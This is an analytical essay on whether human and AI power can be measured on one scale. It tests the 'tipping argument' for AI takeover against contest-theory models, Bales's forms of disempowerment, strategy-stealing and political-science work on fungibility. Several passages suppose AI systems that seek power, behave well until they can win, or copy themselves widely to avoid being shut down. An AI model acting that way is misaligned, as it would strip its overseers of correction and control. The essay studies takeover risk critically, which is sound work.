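# Can power between humans and AI be measured on a single scale?

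## The claim that power is one quantity and flows to the more capable side

In both everyday and academic use, power covers the ability to bring about outcomes and the ability to make other people act differently. Governments hold it through armies, taxes and laws, companies through money and equipment, and individuals through votes, skills and property. So far only people and their organisations have held power, but artificial intelligence (AI) may change that. If AI systems come to outperform people at most intellectual work, they may also come to own some of the wealth, make some of the decisions and run some of the machinery. A superintelligence is a system that exceeds human intellectual ability in essentially every respect, and there is a long-running debate about whether people could share a world with one and keep any real say in it.

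Many contributors to that debate describe power as if it were one quantity. Humans and AI each have a certain amount, and the question is how those amounts change. On this single-scale view, one number can sum up each side's power, so it makes sense to rank the sides and compare their shares. People talk this way about countries, or about presidents and parliaments, usually without harm. Applied to humans and AI, though, the view supports a very strong conclusion.

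### The tipping argument

Roughly, the argument starts from a world in which humans and a far more capable AI each hold some of the power. The AI plans, invents, persuades and organises better than people do, so it can get what they have by outbidding, outwitting or outfighting them. Whatever it gets helps it get more. It also has a reason to keep going, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer people able to interfere. So however power is divided at first, it will keep shifting until the AI holds nearly all of it.

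This is the tipping argument, and it has four premises:

1. All kinds of power fit on one scale.
2. Capability converts into every kind of power.
3. An advantage compounds, so that the side that is ahead pulls further ahead.
4. The stronger side wants what the weaker side holds.

Capability is how well an agent can perform tasks and reach goals with given resources. It differs from the power the agent holds, because a brilliant prisoner has a great deal of capability and very little power. The argument therefore works only if capability can be converted into power, and if each kind of power can be converted into the others, a property political scientists call fungibility.

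The argument needs each premise for a different reason. If advantages do not compound, a lopsided division could settle at, say, nine parts to one. An AI with no use for what people hold might be able to take everything and never do so. If capability does not convert into some kinds of power, the AI could lead in science and wealth while people kept the offices and the legal rights. And without a common scale, it is unclear what "nearly all" of the power would mean, since a side might have nearly all of one kind and little of another. Later sections test each premise against formal models and historical cases.

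### How its proponents put it

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, makes this argument in the essay *Control Inversion* (2025). Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, on Aguirre's site, introduces the essay with a subtitle that states its thesis, that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Jack Clark (2025) quotes the central passage in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research. An ordinary tool gives power to the person who uses it, but Aguirre expects AI to "more and more absorb power" instead as its intelligence, generality and autonomy grow. He concludes that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the winner ends up in conflict with something faster and more strategic than any human group, "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints".

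Aguirre supports this with an analogy about a chief executive who runs at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. An eight-hour night for the executive is 400 hours for everyone else, more than two weeks. The staff mean well, but they cannot wait that long for a signature, so they develop procedures that bypass the executive and move as much authority as possible to people who can act in real time. Clark finds this "quite persuasive". One strength of the analogy is that nobody in the company is hostile or greedy. The executive loses authority simply because the staff cannot wait, which makes the premise about motive much easier to accept than it would be in a story about conquest.

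However, the analogy supports only part of the thesis. In the story, the executive loses a say in the company's daily decisions, but not the salary, shares, house or legal right to dismiss the staff on waking up. To infer the loss of every kind of power from the loss of one, a reader has to add the premises about a common scale and conversion.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, supplies the premise about conversion. It argues that an agent that becomes better than humans at "planning, persuasion, and coordination" can go on to take control of crucial resources and institutions. It adds that a smarter and better organised newcomer then typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and locks in a system that the earlier inhabitants cannot undo. Lock-in is stronger than compounding, because a compounding lead can still shrink if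 luck or policy changes.

Another version of the argument assumes that every agent, human or artificial, maximises control, meaning that it tries to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find better ways of doing all of these. Two such agents come into conflict where their spheres of control overlap. Markets, contracts and courts settle most of those conflicts among people, who are roughly each other's equals. On this view, a superintelligence would have the same drive but much less need to accept such settlements, so it would eventually challenge human authority. The assumption that agents maximise control seems doubtful even for people, who regularly give up control in exchange for money, company or a quiet life. The argument also uses "control" to mean both mastery of the physical environment and command over other agents, which can change independently.

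Even writers who take the danger seriously have been somewhat cautious about these arguments. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) compares humans who build more intelligent agents to people playing with fire, and remarks that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans. But Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Human control over other species has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. The comparison also leaves out that people will shape many of the processes that create and empower AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no such influence over us.

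Writers also disagree about which way power flows. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is "the raw power ASI will confer", along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He gives less weight to a rogue system that escapes control. Nielsen therefore expects the technology to give people dangerous power, whereas Aguirre expects it to absorb power. These forecasts look contradictory on a single scale, but they are compatible if they concern different kinds of power. Small groups could gain the ability to make terrible weapons during the same years in which people in general lost their influence over the economy's direction.

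### Power to and power over

Philosophers and political scientists have long distinguished "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, such as growing food, curing a disease or launching a satellite. "Power over" is the ability to get another agent to do what it would not otherwise do, as an employer can with staff. An agent can have the first without the second, like a hermit who lives on homegrown vegetables.

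The word "control" is ambiguous in the same way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) opens by asking whether human control consists in dictating what other things do, and whether that would be enough to get people what they need and want. Operators control a nuclear power plant in one sense, and a political party or a schoolteacher is "in control" in another. The paper, which draws on cybernetics, control theory and the study of management, treats control as a matter of degree, so a loss of control need not be total. Individuals and groups can lose some control to AI that is far from superintelligent, and this has been possible for a long time.

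In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, then uses this distinction to ask whether humans must lose power as a result, a step that usually goes unexamined. They must if power has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains it, another is disempowered. This is true of illegitimate power over others, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but not of power to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too.

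The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power concerns "power to". Resources, technology and money help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather them, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The quick argument therefore starts with "power to" and ends with "power over", and Bales concludes that it is invalid as it stands.

Talk of shares makes the slip easier, because shares always add up to one, even when the total amount of power changes. Suppose that human "power to" can be scored at 10 units and AI "power to" at 1, and that over some decades the scores rise to 20 and 100. The human share drops from about 91 percent to about 17 percent, even though humans can do twice as much as before. Whether that counts as losing power depends on whether the AI uses its 100 units to interfere with the humans' 20. The scores also assume that power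 can be measured on a single scale. Bales notes that anyone who calls power zero-sum in a quantitative sense has to measure the gains and losses and show that both reduce to a common measure, which would mean establishing that same assumption.

The argument can be repaired by adding premises. An AI might seek power over people because their labour is useful to it, or because people who act freely could switch it off or build a rival. Its "power to" can also hurt people, even if it has no intention of commanding them, by using up limited resources or changing the environment they live in. These premises are claims about how a particular AI would behave in particular circumstances, and they do not follow from the meaning of power.

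### Three ways for humans to lose power

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment.

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" matters, since a good basketball coach has power over the players, with their consent and for their benefit, and does not disempower them.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a decent day-to-day life, with food, shelter, relationships and meaningful projects.
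- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This covers influence of every kind, including that of a human dictator.

Directing people and incapacitating them can occur separately. A wealthy AI that hired people at good wages would have power over them during working hours and might leave their private lives better than before. An AI that consumed the farmland and the fresh water would incapacitate people without giving anyone an order.

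Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps control of most of Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People on Earth govern themselves and live well, so they need not be dominated or incapacitated. But they are disenfranchised, because they have no say in the broad course of civilisation, nearly all of which is happening elsewhere. Measured by resources, humans have kept very little power, since they hold only part of the surroundings of one star among at least a hundred billion. If power is instead measured by the ability to live good lives under their own institutions, they may have lost none. The conclusion of the tipping argument is true of this world on one measure and false on the other, and no further fact about the world settles which measure is right. Bales leaves it partly open whether the word "disempowerment" fits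 the case.

The galaxy case also bears on the premise that the stronger side wants what the weaker side holds. For Bales, much depends on the scope of an AI's goals. A trading system that aims only to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for the world's farmland, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might have a use for everything. To benefit from power over people, an AI has to be strong enough to coerce them but still weak enough to profit from their work or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range a Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists. Above it, an AI would have little reason to command people, though it might still want their land. Even within it, an AI might do better by trading than by fighting, since people would retaliate with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled.

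Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI takeover, envisage radically superior systems with unbounded goals. Bales considers the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if those assumptions hold, but regards the existing arguments for them as speculative.

### Partial arrangements and stability

In a partial arrangement, humans and AI each keep real power over some matters. The galaxy case is one example, and a more ordinary one is a world in which AI systems run most of the economy while people make the laws. According to the tipping argument, such arrangements could arise but could not last.

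An arrangement is stable if it returns to roughly where it was after a small disturbance, so it can last a long time without being stable. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable in this sense, unlike a pencil that happens to stand on its point for a minute. Calling an arrangement stable doesn't mean approving of it. A world in which humans held one percent of the land, and always recovered it after a setback, would also be stable. In the galaxy case, stability would depend on what kept the AI systems away from Earth. Bales suggests this could be some minimal concern for human autonomy, or human weapons that could survive a first attack and make Earth not worth capturing.

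An unstable arrangement can fail in two ways, and each requires different evidence. In an example with a single kind of power, the human share, *s*, starts at 60 percent.

In a slide, the human share shrinks steadily and never settles at a level above zero. If humans lose 3 percent of their remaining share every year, *s* halves about every 23 years and drops below 5 percent after about 82, though the loss in any single year looks small. Writers on gradual disempowerment have something like this in mind.

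In a tip, the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose the share *s* changes at a rate proportional to *s*(*s* − 0.3)(0.6 − *s*), which makes 60 percent a stable level and 30 percent the threshold. If a shock pushes the share down to 50 percent, the rate is positive and the share climbs back toward 60 percent. If a larger shock pushes it down to 25 percent, the rate is negative and the share keeps falling toward zero after the shock has passed.

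Aguirre's phrase "regardless of initial constraints" fits a slide, in which every starting point leads to the same end. With a threshold, the initial constraints matter a great deal because they determine which side humans start on. Decades of records would show a slide as a decline in the human share of power. If there were a threshold, the records could instead show that share holding at 60 percent for as long as anyone had measured it, with no sign of how large a shock it could survive.

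## How shares of a single kind of power slide, settle or tip

Even if all power is of one kind, like money in a single currency, AI won't necessarily end up with nearly all of it. The outcome depends on how fast each side's power grows and whether those growth rates change as one side gets ahead.

### The share equation and its four cases

Let *s* be AI's share of all power, counting every AI system together, so that the human share is 1 − *s*. (The example at the end of the previous section followed the human share instead.) Let *g* be the growth gap, meaning the yearly growth rate of AI's power minus that of human power. Then

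rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × *g*

This follows from the definition of a share, given that the ratio of AI's power to human power grows at the rate *g*. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at an even split and shrinks toward zero at both ends. A gap of 10 percentage points a year between the two growth rates moves the shares by 2.5 points a year when they are equal, but by only about a tenth of a point when AI holds 99 percent.

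If both sides grow at the same rate, *g* is zero and the shares stay constant. An AI that starts with 20 percent keeps 20 percent, however large both sides become. So compounding does not favour the larger side unless that side also grows faster. The shares can last, but they are not stable, because nothing restores them after a disturbance. If a crisis moves AI's share from 20 to 30 percent, it stays at 30, and a long series of such shocks could move the shares almost anywhere.

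If AI's power grows faster than humans' by a constant gap, the human share slides steadily. Suppose the two sides start equal and AI's power grows 10 percentage points a year faster. Humans hold about 27 percent of the total after ten years, 12 percent after twenty and less than 1 percent after about 46. (The ratio of AI power to human power after *t* years is e^(0.1*t*), which passes 99 to 1 in year 46.) If human power grew by 2 percent a year over those 46 years, it would end at about two and a half times its starting level. A gap of 1 point leads to the same shares in about 460 years, which leaves a lot of time for the gap to change.

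There can be a tipping point if the growth gap *g* rises with AI's share *s*. This might happen if the side with more chips and laboratories also improves them faster. For example, if *g* = 0.2(*s* − 0.4), AI grows more slowly than humans while it has less than 40 percent of the power and faster once it has more. AI's share then shrinks if it starts at 35 percent, but if it starts at 45 percent, it reaches 50 percent in about 14 years and 99 percent in about 75. A tipping point requires the gap to change sign. If AI grows faster than humans at every share and the gap only widens, there is no threshold below which AI's share shrinks, and the result is a slide that speeds up.

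If the gap shrinks and then changes sign as AI's share grows, the shares settle at a stable level between the extremes. With *g* = 0.2(0.7 − *s*), AI gains ground until it has 70 percent and loses ground above that. After a small shock, the shares move halfway back to that level in 16 or 17 years. The gap might behave like this if the best opportunities are used up first, so that each further gain is harder, or if AI depends on something that humans supply. Here too the gap must change sign, because a lead that shrinks without reaching zero may only slow the slide.

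In general, a division of power can come to rest wherever the gap is zero. That point is stable if the gap falls as AI's share rises, and a tipping point if the gap rises with it. To know which to expect, we need an account of how one side takes power from the other, which the equation doesn't provide.

### When any advantage takes everything

The harshest assumption is that the stronger side takes whatever the weaker side has. The economist Joshua Gans makes this assumption in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) to study Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Gans borrows the setting from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. It is a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can seize everything from a weaker one without losing anything. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, the only equilibrium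 is one in which the AI owns everything. The size of its lead doesn't matter, so an AI that is 1 percent stronger than the strongest human ends up with as much as one that is a thousand times stronger.

The model also rules out coalitions, so the AI only has to be stronger than each individual person. If people could pool their strength, an AI that could beat any one of them might still lose to several billion of them with armies, police forces and AI systems of their own.

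Gans then asks how the AI would become strong. It starts with no strength and can gain it only by using resources it has taken, so it robs the weakest people first and uses what it takes to become strong enough to rob stronger ones. It continues to the top if, at every level, the next person's holdings are worth more than the resources it needs to gain the extra strength to seize them.

Even in the jungle, an aggressor can have a reason to stop partway. Suppose that human strength runs from 0 to 1, that people at every level own equal amounts adding up to 1, and that reaching strength *y* uses up resources worth *y*². As the AI grows stronger, it gains holdings at a constant rate of 1 per unit of strength, while it uses up resources at a rate of 2*y*. These rates are equal at *y* = 0.5, so the AI does best by robbing the weaker half of humanity and leaving the stronger half alone.

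The paper's main argument is that a paperclip AI might never start gaining power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. A paperclip AI that switched on such a specialist would face the same problem that humans face with a paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger and have different goals, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources and leave none for making paperclips. An AI that understood this would instead build research assistants, which cannot seize anything, and get its materials through trade.

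Gans considers two objections. The first is that a superintelligent AI might be better than we are at giving its offspring the right goal, such as handing over everything they seize. Gans replies that the offspring could never be certain their job was finished, so they would keep their power in case it was needed again. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly, keeping its original goals and creating no separate agent. Gans concedes that the takeover would then happen after all, and that the paper cannot establish how likely this is. More simply, the argument could fail because people build the power-seeking specialist themselves. A government might do so for military advantage, and a paperclip AI's restraint would then make no difference.

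### Decisiveness

In most real struggles a slightly stronger side does not win everything. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which gives each side's success as a function of what the two sides put in. A common version says that

AI's winnings ÷ human winnings = (AI's effort ÷ human effort)^*m*

The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, or how much an advantage in effort increases a side's share of the prize. If AI puts in twice as much effort as humans and *m* is 0.5, it wins about 1.4 times as much as they do. If *m* is 2, it wins four times as much. The jungle is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

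The economist Jack Hirshleifer used this idea to ask when rivals can coexist with no authority above them. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009), the book version of his paper, gives examples such as struggles between countries over resources, gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each contestant divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. The original paper (Hirshleifer, 1995) concludes that such a system can last only if decisiveness is low enough and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

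A simplified version shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose that AI and humans always spend the same fixed fraction of their resources on fighting, and that whatever each side wins becomes its resources for the next round. The ratio of AI's resources to human resources is then raised to the exponent *m* every round. If *m* is 0.5, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, then about 1.7 to 1, and the sides approach equality. If *m* is 2 and AI starts with 55 percent of the resources, it has 60 percent after one round, 83 percent after three and 99.8 percent after five. The threshold between these outcomes is an *m* of 1, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

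A more realistic assumption is that the more capable side also fights better. The table shows what happens if AI gets twice as much effective effort from each unit of resources.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | What happens to AI's share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 67 percent |
| 0.75 | Settles at 89 percent |
| 0.9 | Settles at 99.8 percent |
| 1 | Never settles: the ratio of AI to human resources doubles every round |
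| 2 | Tips at 20 percent: AI takes everything from above that share and loses everything from below it |

The critical value of *m* is still 1, and it would be 1 even if AI fought a thousand times better. In this model, then, superior capability changes where the shares settle but not whether they settle, which depends on decisiveness. Capability still matters, because with *m* at 0.9, merely doubling AI's effectiveness leaves humans with 0.2 percent, a share that is technically stable but could easily be too small to live on. In that case, Hirshleifer's second condition would fail even though the first held.

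Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that success in a contest can mean either the proportion of the prize that a side wins or its probability of winning the whole prize. Everything above used proportions. The appendix to *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses probabilities instead, with the winner taking both sides' resources. It calls contests with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding" and those with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding". A side with a tenth of the resources has a 25 percent chance of winning if the exponent is 0.5 and about a 1 percent chance if it is 2. But even in the poor-rewarding contest, one side ends up with everything. Low decisiveness protects a division of power only when the struggle consists of many partial contests, as in elections or markets. If the strong side can force one final war, low decisiveness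 only improves the weak side's odds of winning it.

### Whether the weaker side fights harder or gives up

In the models so far, each side spends a fixed fraction of its resources on fighting, but real contestants choose how much to spend. Having that choice can help the weaker side a great deal. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, works through a model of Hirshleifer's in which two sides divide their resources between "butter" and "guns". All the butter goes into a common pool, and each side gets a share equal to its share of the guns, so *m* is 1. Each side chooses the split that is best for itself, given the other's split.

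Suppose one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40. In equilibrium each spends 25 on guns, so together they put half of their resources into fighting. The richer side makes 35 units of butter and the poorer side 15, and each receives half of the 50, so they end up with equal incomes. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because the richer side has more to gain from producing, while the poorer side gains more by fighting for what the richer side produces.

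Incomes stay equal as long as the richer side has no more than three times the resources of the poorer one. Beyond that, the poorer side spends everything on guns and still falls behind, but the gap in income is smaller than the gap in resources. When the richer side has nine times the resources, it gets only about twice the income. With 90 units against 10, it spends about 22 on guns and receives about 47 units of butter, while its rival receives about 22.

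In *The Paradox of Power*, a chapter in a handbook of experimental economics, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith state the general result that poorer contestants often improve their relative position because they have reason to fight harder. The richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. In the share equation, extra effort by the side that is behind can make the growth gap shrink as AI's share rises.

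The model's assumptions rather favor humans, though. One is that a gun is equally effective in anyone's hands. If each of AI's guns is as effective as four of ours, the same calculation gives AI twice our income when it starts with 60 units and we start with 40. We would spend 33 of our 40 units on guns, and AI would spend 17 of its 60. The model also describes a single round in which the two sides compete for all the butter. An AI that could hide its output, or keep it where humans could not reach it, would not lose output to a poorer rival in this way.

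In Papazyan's (2024) *Power Consolidation in Groups*, by contrast, the weaker side invests less and falls further behind. The paper treats power as a single stock that families of players build up and pass on. The stock wears out unless its owner keeps investing, and building it quickly takes disproportionately more resources. In each period the players compete for a prize, and their chances of winning depend on the differences between their stocks, rather than the ratios used in Hirshleifer's butter-and-guns model. An extra unit of power is worth most to a player when the contest is close, so a player who is far behind gains little from investing. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

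Three kinds of outcome can be stable in the model in the long run, even though discouragement widens the gap as the leader's share grows. Everyone can hold equal power, a small group can share it equally, or one player can hold it all. Which outcome a society reaches depends on where it starts and on how hard it is to build power. Because the model has only one kind of power, the shared outcomes are direct evidence against the idea that a single kind of power must end up on one side.

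Papazyan's main, less encouraging result is that in a sufficiently large society, equal sharing is no longer stable and power falls into the hands of a few. Competition, which supports sharing among a few players, undermines it among many. The outcome for humans and AI may therefore depend a lot on whether they act as two blocs or as many separate people, companies and AI systems. The model also assumes that all players can build power equally easily, whereas a more capable AI could presumably build it more easily. Its players live for only one period, and Papazyan notes that the results change if players are very patient, which AI systems might be.

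People who are behind seem to try harder or give up depending on what a small effort can achieve. A few saboteurs can cause expensive damage to a large electricity grid, so they have a reason to continue at almost any disadvantage. A company whose products are always a year out of date may have no reason to keep trying.

### Keeping a share by copying what works

Humans might also keep their share without fighting, by copying what the AI does. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world where some AI systems are unaligned, meaning they have goals people did not intend, and others work for people. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence, such as wealth,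 that its holder can later use for many ends.

The name comes from a proof in game theory. In certain symmetric games an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a guaranteed way of winning, the first player could make any move and then use the same method, so the second player cannot have one. Applied to AI, this means that if an unaligned system makes money by building solar farms, people can do the same. If the assumption holds, both sides' influence grows at the same rate and their shares persist, so unaligned systems that began with a tenth of the influence would keep about a tenth.

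The assumption allows humans to use AI to match a superintelligence. People can copy its strategy only if they have AI systems of comparable ability that work for them, and much of the dispute is about whether they could have such systems. Christiano wrote the post partly to set out ways the assumption could fail. A comment on the post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, sorts most of these into three groups.

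- Influence may be easier to gather for some goals than for others. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions around goals that are easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple ones. Profit is easier to check than human flourishing, for example.
- The game may not be zero-sum. A side can threaten to destroy things in order to get a better bargain, or it can work to reduce the other side's resources. Small groups can also leave others to pay for public goods, such as preventing extinction.
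- Humans want things besides influence. They need to stay alive and sane while in contact with the rest of the world, and they have many other preferences that cost resources to satisfy.

These failures would affect the shares differently. If simple goals always attract influence faster, the growth gap is constant and the human share slides toward zero, even if the gap is small. Keeping people alive might take a negligible part of a rich civilisation's budget but a crippling part of a poor one's, so the gap would widen as humans became poorer and there could be a tipping point. Free-riding on public goods helps whichever side is smaller, so it might protect humans once they had fallen behind, but only if the larger side wants the same public goods. An unaligned AI may not care about preventing human extinction, for example.

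Christiano also suggests that an AI which cares more about the distant future than people do may gain a one-time advantage, without changing the basic dynamics. In the share equation, *s* jumps once and the shares then persist again. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai objects that even a single jump could mean losing much of the future's value. Dai also sees a deeper conflict between competing well over the long run and building AI that respects what its users want now, because users make mistakes and cannot copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answers that the AI would serve the preferences people have on reflection, including the wish to acquire useful resources even when they cannot tell which resources those are. His reply depends heavily on this notion of preference, which several participants in the thread found confusing. Christiano adds that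 people may also fail by simply handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Even if every objection to strategy-stealing has an answer, humans who copied perfectly would at most keep their current share of power. They would have no way to recover a share they had already lost.

### Sharing power with systems that want more

Joseph Carlsmith briefly considers an arrangement of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He mostly assumes that humans will try to take back any power that AI systems gain by misbehaving. But they may be unable to, or unwilling to accept the damage it would cause. An AI might have copied itself so widely that removing every copy would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that would make continued conflict extremely destructive. People could then compromise with it, or confine it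 to some limited domain, and keep part of their power.

Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be "quite dire" by then and doubts the arrangement would be stable in the long term. Systems with long-term goals that have already sought power in ways people couldn't correct would still have reasons to seek more, and their continued presence would give them opportunities.

This worry is reasonable, but an AI that wants more power may not get it. Both sides in Hirshleifer's models want as much as they can get, and they still settle into a stable division if conflict is not too decisive. Carlsmith similarly calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have AI of their own. Some routes to power also need physical infrastructure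 that is slow to build and hard to hide, such as chip factories that cost billions of dollars. An AI's gains can also create resistance to further gains, as when a serious incident provokes recalls, new laws or international agreements. Such a response would push the shares back toward the middle.

However, the circumstances Carlsmith describes give some reason to expect the worse cases. People would be sharing power only because they had already failed to correct the AI at least once, which suggests that their usual defences were too weak. The AI might also behave well for years and move against people only when it had a good chance of winning. Carlsmith also points out that if capabilities improve very quickly, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger absolute advantage and leaves less time to respond.

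Such an arrangement would therefore tip if the AI side's advantage compounded faster than the human side could match, or if conflict were so decisive that a modest lead won nearly everything. Either could happen in a world with only one kind of power, but so could a stable division. A world with several kinds of power would be no safer if a lead in each compounded in the same way.

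## When different kinds of power can be added into one number

To say what share of all power AI holds, we need to know the total. Amounts of money in one currency can simply be added up. But if AI systems own patents and data centres while people command armies and sit in parliaments, there is no total until someone decides how many patents a seat in parliament is worth. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether such sums make sense, mostly with countries in mind. Some have calculated them anyway, so there is a record of how well they work.

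### Scope and domain

Robert Dahl, one of the founders of the modern study of power, thought that a claim about someone's influence was close to meaningless unless it gave a scope and a domain. The scope is the matters on which an agent has power, and the domain is the agents over whom it has power. *Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) quotes the question Dahl wanted people to ask when they hear that somebody is influential: "Influential over what actors with respect to what matters?" The same agent can be strong in one scope or domain and weak in another. For example, a tax inspector can make a shopkeeper open the books but can't decide what the shop sells, and has no power over shopkeepers abroad.

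Dahl also described a "lump-of-power fallacy", the mistake of treating power as something an agent either has or lacks, with no differences of degree. Asking whether humans or AI will be "in charge" invites this mistake. In *Power analysis*, Stefano Guzzini (2010) uses the word "lump" for a related habit among international relations theorists, who treat armies, money and diplomacy as parts of one measurable total. The tipping argument can avoid Dahl's fallacy because it deals in shares of power, but it does need the kind of total that Guzzini describes.

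Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), used scope and domain to explain why powerful countries often fail to get their way with weak ones, as the United States had just failed to do in Vietnam. His explanation was that analysts had counted means suited to one task and expected them to work for another. Bombers with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Baldwin thought this more likely than the usual explanation, that the strong country had the means but lacked the skill or the will to use them.

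An asset can even become a liability. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with a nuclear attack would be certain to lose, and a country's nuclear weapons make it harder for one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. Similarly, an AI's skill at persuasion could help it sell things but might also lead people to keep it away from elections. Anyone adding up the AI's power would have to count this skill as positive for one purpose and negative for the other.

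Guzzini identifies another problem with explaining an outcome by a lack of will, which is "not that it is wrong, but that it cannot go wrong". Whatever happens, an analyst can say that the stronger side didn't really try. The tipping argument can be abused in the same way if everything people keep counts as something AI hasn't yet tried to take.

Two agents can also gain power over each other at the same time. In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin imagines Robinson Crusoe handcuffing himself to Friday, so that each can drag the other about. Similarly, when a hospital hands its scheduling to an AI system but keeps the right to retrain it, each can affect what the other does in ways it couldn't before. Measuring power in shares can hide these mutual gains too.

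### Why politics has no money

*Money and Power* mainly examines a comparison made by several leading social scientists, that power is to politics what money is to the economy. Baldwin imagines an economy without money. If it had 500,000 goods, each would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. Once people agree to state all prices in a single good, such as gold or rice, each of the others needs only one price. Someone who owns an oil field, a factory and a herd of pigs can then add up what they are worth.

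Politics has never reached this stage. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as pigs and dollars, but there is no agreement about how many votes a soldier is worth, and no market in which people could trade one for the other. Baldwin concludes that measuring political power is much like measuring purchasing power in a barter economy. He expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be among the more fungible political resources, but thinks none comes close to being as fungible as money is in economic exchange. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a particular kind of power converts easily into others.

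Force is an obvious candidate for a common unit. Talcott Parsons and Karl Deutsch, two of the social scientists Baldwin was answering, compared the role of force behind power to that of gold behind paper money. Some tipping arguments rely on the similar idea that whoever would win a final showdown already holds the real power. Baldwin replies that even gold has no fixed role in an economy, because people have used it in different ways at different times and its value depends on their attitudes to it.

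How much force matters also depends on whether the parties are willing to use it. Baldwin gives the example of a marriage in which both partners are strongly committed to settling disputes without violence. The husband may be physically stronger, but this gives him little advantage in an argument about where to live. The example is less reassuring when applied to AI, because it depends on both sides keeping that commitment. If an AI would use force whenever it benefited from doing so, its chances of winning a fight would affect every other negotiation.

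Institutions also affect how fungible power is. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party can get a person their way at home, in shops and on the street, whereas in a constitutional state a police officer's badge gives authority only for certain purposes and over certain people. Parsons thought that a complex political system needed a general currency of power, but Baldwin suspects that we might not want one even if we could have it, because restrictions on where each kind of power works help to limit government. If so, a society that forbids the sale of votes and judgeships is deliberately making power harder to add up. While those rules hold, they also make it harder for a rich AI to buy every other kind of power.

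### The case for ranking states anyway

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential defender of the single-scale view of states, wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a state's rank depends on how it scores on all of the following together: population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He thought these could not be weighed separately because states use them in combination. A country with a huge army and a collapsing economy, for example, isn't a great power on military strength alone. But Waltz needed only a rough ranking, since his theory depends on how many great powers there are. It is much easier to agree that there were two in 1970 than to agree on each one's share of the world's power.

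Replying to critics in 1986, Waltz accepted that power is less fungible than money but argued that it is highly fungible for strong states, which have a greater variety of capabilities. If he is right, this is important for thinking about a superintelligence. But a state can have many kinds of power without being able to convert one into another. A country with a strong army and a strong currency can use the army for defence and the currency for trade without exchanging one for the other.

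Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, ranked military power as less fungible than wealth and political skill but much more fungible than assets such as geography. He argued that armed force has effects outside war because security shapes what else countries can do, and because a government can link military protection to concessions on other matters. For example, an ally that depends on American troops has a reason to be helpful about trade or currencies.

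This kind of linkage is real, but it can also hurt the side that uses it. Baldwin considers the claim that Soviet military power helped Moscow dominate Eastern Europe economically and politically, and finds the opposite claim about as plausible in some respects. He suspects that the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia created lasting resentment. So even where force converts into other kinds of power, the rate of exchange could be poor or negative, and is hard to know in advance.

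The best argument for adding comes from Baldwin's own definition of liquidity, under which an asset is liquid if its owner can use it to get many things, from many people, quickly. The same asset can therefore be illiquid over a month and fairly liquid over thirty years. A government can't turn an army into a university system in a few months, but it can cut the military budget and spend a few decades training teachers. More power is fungible in the long run than in the short run, and the tipping argument is about the long run. An AI that works much faster than people might need far less time to make such conversions. Still, slow conversions give others time to notice and object, so long-run fungibility helps the tipping argument less when the conversions have to go through human institutions.

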